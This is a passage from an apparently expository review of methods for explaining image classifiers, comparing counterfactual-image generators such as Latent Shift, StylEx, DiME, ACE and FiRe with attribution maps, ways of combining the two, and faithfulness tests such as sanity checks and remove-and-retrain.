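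Distance is also a problem because, as Zaher and colleagues note, distances in the latent space do not reflect those on the manifold. A latent step of a given length might visibly widen the heart in one X-ray and do almost nothing in another. Even with a perfect measure of distance, the closest counterfactual would not always be the most useful explanation. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues consider a face that the classifier scores as halfway between smiling and serious, where a faint combination of unrelated pixel changes would be enough to alter the classification. They would prefer a larger but clearer change to the mouth alone.

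### Latent Shift

Cohen and colleagues designed Latent Shift to be as simple as possible. Its generator is the decoder D of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into latent numbers z and rebuild it. The autoencoder and the classifier f can come from different places, as long as both provide gradients. Instead of repeating small steps until the classifier's output reaches a target, the method takes a single step:

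z′ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z, and x′ = D(z′).

The method computes the derivative once, at the original image, and λ sets how far to go in that direction. A negative λ lowers the score. Suppose the latent space had only two numbers and the derivative were (0.3, −0.4). With λ = −2, the latent numbers would shift by (−0.6, 0.8), and the score would fall by about 2 × (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. This figure is approximate because the derivative changes along the way.

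Cohen and colleagues trained the autoencoder, which had a 4,608-dimensional latent space, on X-rays from four large collections. A small λ leaves the prediction unchanged and a large one distorts the chest, so their program searches for the range of λ over which the prediction falls by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other. It then decodes a series of images across that range and joins them into a short video. The researchers found diseases easiest to recognise when the video removed them, whereas earlier work had exaggerated them.

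The autoencoder does not depend on the classifier, so researchers can use it to compare several classifiers on the same X-ray. Cohen and colleagues compared two cardiomegaly classifiers this way. One seemed to rely mostly on the right side of the patient's heart and the other on both sides. The autoencoder was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the classifiers.

Because of this independence, the decoder may be unable to reproduce the features the classifier uses. If a classifier responds to a fine texture in the lung and the decoder blurs it away, no value of λ will restore it. The series also starts from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the X-ray rather than the X-ray itself, and the classifier may score the two differently.

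### StylEx and AttFind

StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style*, deals with this by training the generator for one particular classifier. It is based on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. StyleGAN2 controls each image through many style coordinates, and earlier researchers had found that changing one coordinate often changes a single visible property. However, an ordinary StyleGAN2 learns whatever varies in its training images, whether or not the classifier uses it.

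Lang and colleagues made three additions. An encoder E turns a real image into a latent vector, so that StylEx can explain actual photographs and not only images the GAN has invented. They then append the classifier's output C(x) to this vector, and the generator computes the style coordinates from the two together. As a result, the coordinates can depend directly on the classifier's score. The third addition is a classifier loss, which penalises a reconstructed image x̂ if the classifier treats it differently from the original:

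L_cls = KL(C(x̂) ‖ C(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If the classifier gives the original 0.95 for "sick" and 0.05 for "healthy", but gives the reconstruction 0.5 for each, the loss is about 0.83. A reconstruction that looks right but omits a small lesion therefore incurs a penalty. (Without the classifier in training, a generator of retina images produced only healthy ones.) The full training loss is

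L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls,

where L_adv is the usual contest with the discriminator, L_reg keeps the generator's behaviour smooth, and L_rec compares the reconstruction with the original in its pixels, in its general appearance and in its encoding.

This gives thousands of style coordinates, but only a few matter for the classifier's output. A procedure called AttFind searches for the ones that push images towards a class y, as follows.

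1. It takes a set of images that the classifier does not assign to y. In every image it shifts each style coordinate up and then down, and records how the logit for y changes.
2. It averages the changes over all the images. If a coordinate raises the logit on average in both directions, AttFind ignores it as inconsistent.
3. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect, and removes the images in which this shift alone had a large effect.
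4. It repeats the search on the remaining images until none are left or it has found as many coordinates as the user asked for.

The removal in the third step stops AttFind from returning ten versions of the same property, because later coordinates are chosen to explain images that the earlier ones did not. For a single image, StylEx then ranks the coordinates by their effect on that image and shows one altered picture for each, or changes several coordinates at once.

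Lang and colleagues tested how often up to ten such changes could flip a decision, using 1,000 images per classifier. The changes flipped the decision for 94% of faces with a classifier of perceived age and 91% of leaves with a classifier of plant disease, but for only 25% of cats and dogs. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that reaching 94% required changing 40 coordinates. For the leaves and for a classifier of diabetic eye disease, the top coordinates matched known signs of disease, although nobody had labelled those signs for StylEx.

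The drawback is that each new classifier needs a newly trained GAN. Cohen and colleagues cite this as a reason people had been slow to adopt such methods, since GANs are difficult and time-consuming to train.

### Diffusion models: DiME and ACE

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiME, which they believed to be the first method to use diffusion models for this purpose. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The noisy version of an image x at step t is

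z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where ε is random noise and α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t increases. A network learns to undo this one step at a time. If it starts from pure noise, it produces a new image. If it starts from a moderately noisy photograph, it returns a similar photograph, because the coarse structure has survived.

DiME makes use of the second case. It adds noise to the original for 60 of 200 steps and then removes it again, pushing each step towards the target class:

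z_{t−1} = μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t) · ∇L + random noise.

Here μ is the network's estimate of the slightly cleaner image and Σ is its variance. The loss L combines the classifier's error on the target class with a measure of how different the image looks from the original. The classifier influences the process through the gradient of L.

The difficulty is that the classifier learned from clean photographs, so its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. At every step, DiME therefore runs the denoising all the way to a clean image x_t, computes the gradient there and divides it by √α_t to apply it to the noisy image. The factor comes from solving the noise formula for x:

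x = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε) / √α_t.

A small change in z_t changes x by 1/√α_t times as much, so the gradient doubles when α_t = 0.25. This shortcut avoids computing the exact gradient, which would have to pass back through all the denoising steps and would take too much memory.

Jeanneret and colleagues tested whether DiME needs to compute its gradients from clean images. When they took the gradient directly from the noisy image, only 20% of attempts changed the classifier's decision, compared with 98% for DiME. With no guidance, 9% did. But producing the clean images takes a lot of computation. Denoising from step 60, then from step 59 and so on takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 runs of the diffusion model per explanation, which agrees with their estimate of about 1,800.

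On photographs of celebrities, DiME's images were much more realistic than those of earlier methods. For smiles, it scored 3.2 on FID, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images (lower is better). DiVE, an earlier method, scored 36.8 when Jeanneret and colleagues ran it long enough to flip 92% of the decisions.

ACE, which the same researchers published a year later, uses the diffusion model as a filter. It runs an ordinary adversarial attack on the pixels, but passes the attacked image through the filter F before it reaches the classifier:

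minimise L_class(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x).

F adds a little noise (5 steps out of 50) and then removes it. This removes faint adversarial patterns, so the attack makes progress only through changes that the diffusion model preserves, such as a raised corner of the mouth. Using so few steps makes it practical to compute the gradient through the whole filter. ACE needs about 500 runs of the diffusion model per explanation and is 3.6 times faster than DiME.

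The filter also changes things it should leave alone. An attempt to add a smile might alter the person's hairstyle, for example. ACE fixes this in a second stage. It first makes a mask m, which is 1 where the attacked image differs most from the original and 0 elsewhere. Then it applies RePaint, a technique that others had developed to fill in missing parts of pictures. It goes back to the noisy version of the new image and removes the noise again, but before each step it replaces everything outside the mask with the original image at the same noise level:

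x_t ← m · x_t + (1 − m) · x_t(original).

Replacing the surroundings at every step, instead of pasting them in at the end, helps the diffusion model match the new mouth to the old face. In the finished picture, everything outside the mask is identical to the original photograph. The viewer also gets the mask, which shows where the changes are.

ACE did less well on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs. When Jeanneret and colleagues tried to turn zebras into sorrel horses and vice versa, it changed the classifier's decision in 47% or 81% of cases, depending on the distance measure. They suggest that the classifier uses many factors at once, including the background. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) presents DVCE, a method that works for any ImageNet classifier but needs a second classifier that resists adversarial attacks. DVCE adjusts the gradient of the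 classifier being explained to stay close to that of the second. According to *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), when the two gradients point in very different directions, the result mainly follows the second classifier. The image might then explain that classifier instead of the intended one.

Diffusion models also partly answer the complaint that a counterfactual shows only one route across the decision boundary. DiME produces different pictures with different random noise. The average perceptual difference between five counterfactuals for the same photograph was 0.213 for DiME, 0.110 for ACE and 0.044 for DiVE, which was explicitly designed to produce varied results. Jeanneret and colleagues explain that some of DiME's variety comes from the background and other parts that should not have changed, so a higher score is not necessarily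 better.

### Invertible networks

The methods above all combine a classifier with a separate generator, and the two may represent an image quite differently. An invertible network avoids this because it can run in both directions. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, trained one to distinguish two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks, and it was 96.7% accurate. The network φ turns an image x into a feature vector z = φ(x), and a linear classifier computes the logit:

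f(x) = w·φ(x) + b.

To make a counterfactual, one moves the features along w and runs the network backwards:

x′ = φ⁻¹(z + αw).

The new logit is w·(z + αw) + b, a change of α(w·w). Take w = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 2. Since w·w = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the logit rises by 2. If the original features are z = (−1, −0.5) and b = 0, the original logit is −0.6 − 0.4 = −1, a probability of 0.27. The features move by (1.2, 1.6) to (0.2, 1.1), and the new logit is 0.12 + 0.88 = 1, a probability of 0.73. With half the step, α = 1, the logit is 0, which is on the decision boundary.

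This is Latent Shift under ideal conditions. The derivative of the logit with respect to z is w everywhere, so the single step is exact, and φ⁻¹ reconstructs the original image perfectly. The method also needs no search. *ECINN* (2021), which uses a similar closed-form correction, needs one forward pass and one inverse pass per counterfactual.

This method explains only classifiers that are themselves invertible, and most are not. An invertible network can generate counterfactuals for another classifier, but then the two models are separate again and the exact formula no longer holds.

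Invertibility doesn't guarantee realism either. An autoencoder with a small latent space can produce only a narrow range of images, but an invertible network has as many latent numbers as pixels, so every possible array of pixels, including static, has its own place in the latent space. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) demonstrates the problem using artificial data with a hole in the middle. Paths through the latent space of a normalizing flow, a common type of invertible network, went straight across the hole. The paper proposes a measure of distance that makes paths through regions without data count as longer.

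### Localised edits

Much of the work since ACE has tried to confine the changes to a small part of the image and to speed up the search. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* chooses small, important regions in advance and allows changes only there. *MaskDiME* (2026) instead uses the classifier's gradients to update the region during the search, and needs no training beyond that of the diffusion model.

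Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, identify a trade-off in methods like DiME. Early on, when the image is very noisy, large changes are possible but hard to confine to one place. Changes made later, when little noise is left, are easy to control but may be too small to alter the decision. FiRe therefore stays at one moderate noise level. A flow model, a relative of the diffusion model, predicts the clean image in one step, so the classifier gets a clean input without the many steps DiME needs. FiRe then corrects the noisy version and repeats the process up to 15 times, stopping once the target class reaches a probability of 0.85.

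In each round, FiRe selects the pixels with the largest classifier gradients, such as the top 5% for smiles, and keeps the largest connected patch. It uses two masks. One covers all the patches selected so far, so that a half-finished change can continue. The other covers only the current patch, with soft edges, and determines which changes appear in the picture.

Zeng and colleagues tested what each part of FiRe contributed by adding the parts one at a time, using smiles as the test case. With the usual decreasing noise, the flow model changed 90% of the decisions and had an FID of 31.5. A fixed noise level raised the share of changed decisions to 95% and lowered the FID to 19.1. Adding the two masks brought these to 99.9% and 4.0, and adaptive step sizes and early stopping reduced the FID to 2.0. FiRe also removed pacemakers from chest X-rays and changed the classifier's decision every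 time. The masks seem to matter most, but they come from an input gradient averaged over slightly noisy copies of the image. If the gradient misses a feature, for instance because the score has levelled off, FiRe may never edit it.

*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation*, a 2026 workshop paper, returns to an autoencoder instead of using a diffusion model. Its method first runs a short unrestricted search in latent space, adds up the gradients to find where the changes concentrate, and then repeats the search within that area. On 100 photographs of zebras and sorrels, the method flipped 99% of the decisions, but on celebrity faces its images were less realistic than those of most diffusion methods.

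The same paper suggests that FID, which researchers use to measure realism, can favour unrealistic images. Editing the pixels directly, within a mask from integrated gradients, gave an FID of 26.8, the best of all the variants, and flipped 95% of the decisions. Yet the paper describes pixel edits as full of artefacts and "void of semantic meaning". Presumably they scored well because most of the photograph was untouched. Jeanneret and colleagues had already noticed this bias in 2023 and proposed a version of FID that compares the counterfactuals with a separate set of photographs.

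Other recent work changes the basic design. In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) train a flow model that moves an image directly towards a chosen class, pixel by pixel, and report that it needs much less computation than GANs or diffusion models. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model through a layer of named concepts, which users can switch on and off. This avoids the problem of noisy inputs, but the counterfactuals explain the built-in classifier, not one the user already has. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) extends diffusion counterfactuals to models that predict a number instead of a class.

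### Counterfactuals for foundation models

Many current classifiers are a small final layer on top of a foundation model, a large network such as CLIP that others have trained on a broad collection of images. The foundation model turns an image into a list of numbers, z. It does not classify the image, so it has no decision boundary for a counterfactual to cross.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues get around this with a method called DiDAE, which leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains a diffusion decoder to turn z back into an image. The method also needs a dictionary, a set of directions in the space of z that ideally correspond to one concept each. The directions can come from labelled attributes or from an automatic method such as a sparse autoencoder, which describes each image with a few entries from a long list. To make a counterfactual, DiDAE moves z along one direction until it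 reaches the highest or lowest value found in real images, then decodes the result. A second code preserves details that z does not determine, such as pose and layout.

To explain a classifier, DiDAE first fits a linear approximation to its outputs, w·z + b. The example from the invertible network shows why separate directions help. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and a score of −1, a step of length 1 along w reaches the boundary but changes both coordinates. If the first coordinate stands for hair colour and the second for make-up, both change in the picture, and the viewer can't tell which mattered. Changing hair colour alone takes a step of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and changing make-up alone takes 1/0.8 = 1.25. These steps are longer, but each picture shows only one change. This works only if the dictionary separates hair colour from make-up.

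The linear approximation can be wrong, so DiDAE runs every picture through the real classifier. It counts a flip only if the decision changes and the intended concept has moved in the right direction. In one test, Bender, Kunz and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, using photographs selected to make water jets a shortcut. The approximation predicted 444 flips for the water-jet direction, and 92 passed the check. For another direction, which would have ranked second based on the approximation alone, it predicted 309 flips, and only 4 passed.

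They also found a shortcut that nobody had planted, in a classifier trained to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The classifier responded to the view down a railway track and labelled some pictures of empty track "freight car". After they retrained it with the counterfactuals, its average accuracy across the four combinations of car type and track rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. The discovery is more impressive than the repair, because the original classifier had misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars in photographs with tracks, which left little to correct. Many of the counterfactuals also rearranged the whole scene instead of just adding rails, so they are poor examples of a minimal change.

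### Cost, access and training

The table compares what the main methods need. The times come from different hardware and image sizes, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Separate training | Work per counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Shift | Gradients | Autoencoder, reusable for other classifiers | One gradient, then one decoding per picture |
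| StylEx | Gradients in training, then outputs | GAN and encoder for each classifier | One generated picture per attribute tested |
| DiME | Gradients | Diffusion model, reusable | About 1,800 diffusion runs |
| ACE | Gradients | Diffusion model, reusable | About 500 diffusion runs |
| Invertible network | All weights, and it must be invertible | None | One forward and one inverse pass |
| FiRe | Gradients | Flow model, reusable; 8.5 to 20.4 hours on four GPUs | Up to 15 updates, about 0.4 s |
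| DiDAE | Outputs | Decoder and dictionary, reusable; a linear fit for each classifier | One edit and one decoding, 0.02 to 3 s |

Speed is no longer a strong argument against counterfactuals. Zeng and colleagues generated 1,000 of them in 6.37 minutes, or about 0.4 seconds each. That is slower than Grad-CAM, but in the same range as integrated gradients and faster than the times reported for LIME, ReX and occlusion. Bender, Kunz and colleagues measured DiDAE at up to 48 counterfactuals per second on simple synthetic images and 14 per second on faces, while DiME and ACE took 30 to 50 seconds for each one. On microscope slides of tissue, DiDAE took three seconds per counterfactual.

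Most of the methods in the table still work only when the classifier's gradients are available, whereas LIME and ReX need only its outputs. DiDAE can also work from outputs, but it depends on how well a linear function of the foundation model's numbers can approximate the classifier.

These times also leave out training the generator, which is now much of the work. DiME's diffusion model needs no labels, but it needs images like those the classifier was trained on, and hospitals often can't share them. For everyday photographs, Bender, Kunz and colleagues supply a trained decoder and use a public dictionary, so the user only has to fit the linear approximation. Someone with a classifier for an unusual kind of scan would still have to train a generator first, possibly on a few hundred images.

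## The case for combining the two

Some researchers want both attribution maps and counterfactual images because the two provide different information, and some argue that each can make up for a weakness in the other. Attribution methods need something to replace a missing feature, and a generator can supply a more realistic replacement than a black square. When a counterfactual image changes several things at once, as it often does, an attribution method can estimate how much each change affected the score.

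### Filling covered regions with a generator

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a freight car, which a classifier labelled correctly with a probability of 0.83. Greying out the background and leaving the car in place reduced the probability to 0.003. It was 0.90 when a generator filled the same regions with plausible scenery, so the grey patches themselves had caused the drop.

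FIDO, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids such patches by using an inpainting GAN, a generator trained to fill holes in photographs. To estimate the classifier's output for class c when it can't see a region r, one averages over plausible contents of that region:

p(c | x₋ᵣ) = E[p(c | x₋ᵣ, x̂ᵣ)].

Here x₋ᵣ is the visible part of the image and x̂ᵣ is a filling the generator produces to match it. There are far too many possible regions to test all of them, so FIDO searches for a good one.

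1. It gives every pixel a probability θ of staying visible, which starts at 0.5.
2. It draws a batch of random masks from these probabilities, and the generator fills in the hidden pixels.
3. It runs the classifier on the filled images and computes the loss −s + λ · (number of visible pixels), where s is the logit for the original class.
4. It adjusts θ to reduce the loss and repeats the process for 300 batches, which takes about a minute per image.

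The final values of θ are the attribution map. Pixels with high values are those that must stay in the image for the classifier to give the same answer when the generator fills in the rest.

Chang and colleagues scored each map by cropping the photograph to a box around the marked pixels and running the classifier on the enlarged crop. Lower scores are better, and come from a small box and a confident classifier. FIDO scored −0.02 when it filled the gaps with the GAN, 0.77 with blur and 0.84 with the average colour, while Grad-CAM scored 0.43. But FIDO was poor at locating objects. Its boxes failed to match human-drawn ones for 57% of photographs, compared with 42% for Grad-CAM and 47% for a fixed box in the middle of the picture. Chang and colleagues did not expect a close match, since FIDO marks few pixels and some of them belong to the context, such as the net around a fish.

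Agarwal and Nguyen attribute part of the problem to the search itself. FIDO keeps the object and has the generator produce the background, whereas inpainting models learn to do the reverse. In Agarwal and Nguyen's tests on birds, the generator pasted feathers and beaks into the background. They therefore searched for the smallest region whose replacement removes the label. Chang and colleagues had tried this too but found more artefacts, probably because there are many ways to lower the score for one class when there are 999 others. Agarwal and Nguyen's method did better than FIDO on all three of their accuracy measures. But it also searches differently, so the comparison doesn't show which objective is better.

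In their cleaner experiment, they added a generator to three existing methods and changed nothing else. They used each map to rank the pixels of 2,000 ImageNet photographs from most to least important, blacked them out in that order, and averaged the classifier's confidence over the process, so a lower score means a better map. Adding the generator lowered the score from 0.200 to 0.177 for occlusion, from 0.136 to 0.117 for LIME, and from 0.153 to 0.131 for a revised version of Fong and Vedaldi's method. The gains in locating objects were smaller, with the revised method's error falling only from 24.4% to 24.0%.

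The generator also made LIME's maps more consistent from one run to the next. The classifier had labelled about a fifth of LIME's greyed-out images "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom), whatever the photograph showed. Such images provide little information about which superpixels matter.

However, the map depends on the generator as well as the classifier. When Agarwal and Nguyen covered part of the freight car with a grey square, the probability fell from 0.83 to 0.39. When the generator filled the square instead, it redrew that part of the car and the probability was 0.84. Occlusion would therefore assign that part a high attribution and the generator version would assign it none, although the classifier may well have used it. A generator that filled the square with something else could have produced a different map. Chang and colleagues acknowledged that FIDO can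 only be as good as its generator, and expected generators to improve.

Image generators have improved, but their flaws still limit how they can be used to test attribution maps. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to fill the regions that attribution maps rank highest. The method leaves out classes that Stable Diffusion can't draw well, and it replaces patches because the generator handles scattered single pixels poorly. It also replaces at most half of the image, because beyond that Stable Diffusion often adds another object.

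### Why subtraction is not enough

The obvious way to turn a counterfactual into a map is to subtract it from the original image. The resulting difference map shows every pixel the generator changed, whether or not that affected the classifier.

Suppose the counterfactual for an enlarged heart darkens a strip along the heart's edge by 0.3 and a corner of the X-ray by 0.5, and that the logit rises by 10 per unit of brightness in the strip but doesn't depend on the corner. The difference map gives the strip 0.3 and the corner 0.5, so the corner looks more important. Integrated gradients, with the counterfactual as the baseline, multiplies each difference by the average gradient between the two images. The strip now gets 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the corner gets 0.5 × 0 = 0. The total, 3, equals the drop in the logit. A pixel gets a nonzero score only if the generator changed it and the classifier responds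 to the change. A feature that supported the decision but stayed the same in the counterfactual gets a score of zero.

### The counterfactual as a baseline

In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to several attribution methods. They trained a CycleGAN for each pair of classes, independently of the classifier, and used it to translate an image of one class into the other. They kept the result only if the classifier gave the new class a probability of at least 0.8. Then they computed an attribution map with the translated image as the baseline. For Grad-CAM, which has no baseline, they multiplied the gradients by the difference between the two images' feature maps.

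The pair of images also provides a test of the map. Eckstein and colleagues copied the highest-ranked pixels from the original into the counterfactual, softened the edges, and measured how far the classifier moved back towards its original answer. They repeated this with larger regions and plotted the recovery against the share of the image copied. The area under this curve, which they call the DAC score, runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means a small region restores most of the original decision.

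The experiments used handwritten digits, two sets of artificial shapes, and electron microscope images of synapses in fly brains. The synapse classifier identifies which neurotransmitter a synapse releases. Human experts can't do this from the images, so nobody could judge the attribution maps for those images by eye.

| Map | Digits | Synapses | Odd or even number of triangles | Which shape is missing |
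|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, usual baseline | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, counterfactual baseline | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM with counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Difference map | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The counterfactual improved every method on every dataset. But the test favours maps made from the same pair of images, since copying a pixel that is identical in both has no effect. An ordinary map scores lower for marking such pixels even if the classifier relies on them. The difference map is a fairer comparison because it uses the same pair. Compared with it, integrated gradients has a clear advantage on the synapses, the only natural photographs among the four datasets, and none on the other three. Presumably the CycleGAN altered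 little besides the relevant feature in the other, simpler pictures, so the attribution step had little to filter out.

The method also doesn't scale to many classes, because it needs a CycleGAN for each pair. Ten classes need 45 CycleGANs, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would need 499,500. Eckstein and colleagues doubt that a CycleGAN could usefully turn a mouse into a tree. They also discarded every image whose translation failed, which they admit may bias the results.

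More recent work has tested the idea on medical images. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, argue that the baseline for a diseased patient should be a plausible healthy version of the same image. They prove that if this counterfactual differs from the original only in the diseased pixels, integrated gradients gives every other pixel a score of zero, because those pixels are the same in both images. They also prove that with an imperfect counterfactual, the map's error is at most a constant times the distance between the baseline and the perfect counterfactual. This limits only the worst case, so a closer baseline could still give a worse map for a particular image.

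Replacing a black baseline with an autoencoder's counterfactual reduced the share of each attribution map's weight that fell outside the experts' outline of the disease. The share fell from 85% to 72% for pressure recordings of the oesophagus, from 92% to 88% for chest X-rays and from 65% to 61% for brain scans. For difference maps made from the same counterfactuals, the shares were 87%, 97% and 89%. This is better evidence against plain subtraction than Eckstein and colleagues' results, because the difference maps put more weight outside the outline than the attribution maps did on all three datasets.

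Using a real image of a healthy person as the baseline didn't work as well. When the image was picked at random, 83%, 94% and 75% of the weight fell outside the outlines, so it seems to matter that the counterfactual shows the same patient. But on chest X-rays, a blurred copy of the image did about as well as a baseline as the counterfactuals. All these figures measure agreement with experts, not faithfulness. Geiger and colleagues also tried removing pixels in order of importance, but decided they couldn't separate the effect of losing a feature from the effect of an unnatural image.

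### Scores for named attributes

A map of pixels still leaves the viewer to put the change into words. Jeremy Goldwasser and Giles Hooker, in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, instead describe each counterfactual with a list of scores for attributes such as make-up or facial hair. For each attribute a, they train a small model gₐ to predict whether an image has it. The attribute's score is the change in this prediction between the original x and the counterfactual x′:

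φₐ = (gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x)) / (range of the attribute).

For a yes-or-no attribute, the range is 1. For example, if the predicted probability of lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.2, lipstick scores −0.7. To summarise a classifier's behaviour, one reverses the signs of the scores wherever the counterfactual lowered the classifier's output, then averages the scores over many images. A positive average means the attribute is associated with a higher output.

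Goldwasser and Hooker tested this on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. They used StyleGAN3 as the generator and modelled the attributes with logistic regressions on its latent variables, fitted to 10,000 images. This takes much less computation than training a neural network for every attribute. They averaged 100 counterfactuals for each of three classifiers, which judged whether a face was young, attractive or male. Make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows were associated with "young" and "attractive" and counted against "male", while facial hair counted towards it.

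The scores can only describe labelled attributes. In one counterfactual for the gender classifier, the person's hair became much shorter, but CelebA has no label for hair length, so no score recorded the change. The closest label was wavy hair, which ranked among the top attributes for that classifier. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the classifier relies on waviness.

A more serious problem, I think, is that the formula for φₐ doesn't contain the classifier. It measures how much an attribute changed, not how much the change affected the classifier's output, so it is a difference map with attributes in place of pixels. If the generator usually adds lipstick whenever it adds make-up, both will score highly even if the classifier responds to only one. Goldwasser and Hooker found the top attributes "highly intuitive", but one would expect that from a generator trained on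 the same celebrities. One could test the scores by changing one attribute at a time and running the classifier on each picture, much as DiDAE does with its concept directions.

### Using maps to guide the counterfactual

The combination also works in reverse, with an attribution map determining where the generator may make changes. FiRe and *MaskDiME* both do this with the classifier's gradients. An earlier example is *SAFE* (Samadi, Shirian and colleagues, 2023), which explains a network that decides whether a car should stop or go. Its GAN receives a Grad-CAM map s along with the road scene, and training penalises changes outside the highlighted area:

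L_fuse = ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − s)‖₁,

where ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The flip rate was 94%, compared with 55% for a similar GAN without the map. In one scene, the car in front faded away and the decision changed from "stop" to "go".

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, argue that counterfactuals are nearly impossible to interpret without limits on which parts of the image can change. In their example, an unrestricted method turned a jay into a bulbul, another bird, by changing its head, its feathers, the branch it sat on and even the copyright caption. Their method adds up the integrated gradients scores in small squares and lets a generator repaint only the highest-scoring squares. When it repainted about 10% of the image, it flipped 95% of decisions between zebras and sorrel horses. Because only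 that area was repainted, the viewer knows that the cause lies somewhere within it.

A high flip rate from repainting the regions an attribution map selects is weak evidence that the map found the area the classifier originally relied on, because a strong enough generator can flip the decision by repainting almost any region. When Sobieski and colleagues repainted arbitrary regions covering 10% to 20% of the image, they still flipped 88% of the decisions on zebras and sorrels and 97% in two tasks with cats.

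Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, use a map but no generator to explain mistakes between similar species. They take the grid of features from the classifier's last convolutional layer and score each position by how much the prediction drops when they suppress the features around it. They replace the highest-scoring feature with a similar one from a correctly classified photograph, and repeat until the classifier gives the right answer. They then compare the original and edited grids to produce two maps, one of the regions behind the mistake and one of the regions that corrected it. For a cactus wren misclassified as a roadrunner, the head supported the wrong answer and the feet supported the right one.

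Zhang and colleagues tested their maps by restoring the pixels of a blurred photograph in order of importance. On bird photographs, the classifier's average confidence was 43% with their maps, 41% with the best competing method and 36% with Grad-CAM. Their method uses no generator, so a generator's prior cannot affect the result, but it also produces no counterfactual image, because the altered features exist only inside the network.

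## Whether each explanation matches what the classifier does

Researchers cannot directly look up what a deep network responds to, so they test faithfulness indirectly. They test attribution maps by randomising the classifier to see whether the map changes, deleting the highest-ranked pixels to see whether the output changes, or training a classifier to use a chosen feature and checking whether the map marks it. They can test a counterfactual image by running the classifier on it to see whether the output changes as intended, but adversarial examples also pass this test. Most studies cover only one of the two kinds of explanation, so it is hard to say which is more faithful.

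### Randomising the classifier

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing the weights with random numbers should change the map. For the classifier f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. They randomised deep networks layer by layer, from the output down to the pixels, and measured at each stage how well the new map correlated with the original.

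The maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially when layers of the network were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a classifier.

Adebayo and colleagues then trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised their training images, with accuracy above 95%, but could only guess on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence, although the network had learned nothing useful about digits.

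With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the absolute values of the scores stayed correlated with the original ones. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because the method multiplies each result by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a linear classifier and a black baseline, the score is xᵢwᵢ, so random weights produce a speckled copy of the photograph. Someone who sees the bird in this map may well conclude that the network was using it.

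*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same problem for layer-wise relevance propagation and presents a modified version that removes much of the bird from the map. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to HiT, a vision transformer designed to produce patch-level explanations, and reports that its maps change a great deal.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Passing it is not sufficient, because a program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would produce a different map for each network and pass. The test's results also conflict with other measures of quality. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation does very well on several of them.

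### Deleting pixels and retraining

Deletion tests, such as the one Agarwal and Nguyen used, share a problem with the covering methods. A drop in the classifier's score could come from the lost evidence or from the unfamiliar holes in the image.

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution in 2018 called remove and retrain. They deleted the top-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trained a new network on what was left, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy means that the deleted pixels contained information useful for classification. Many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking of the pixels.

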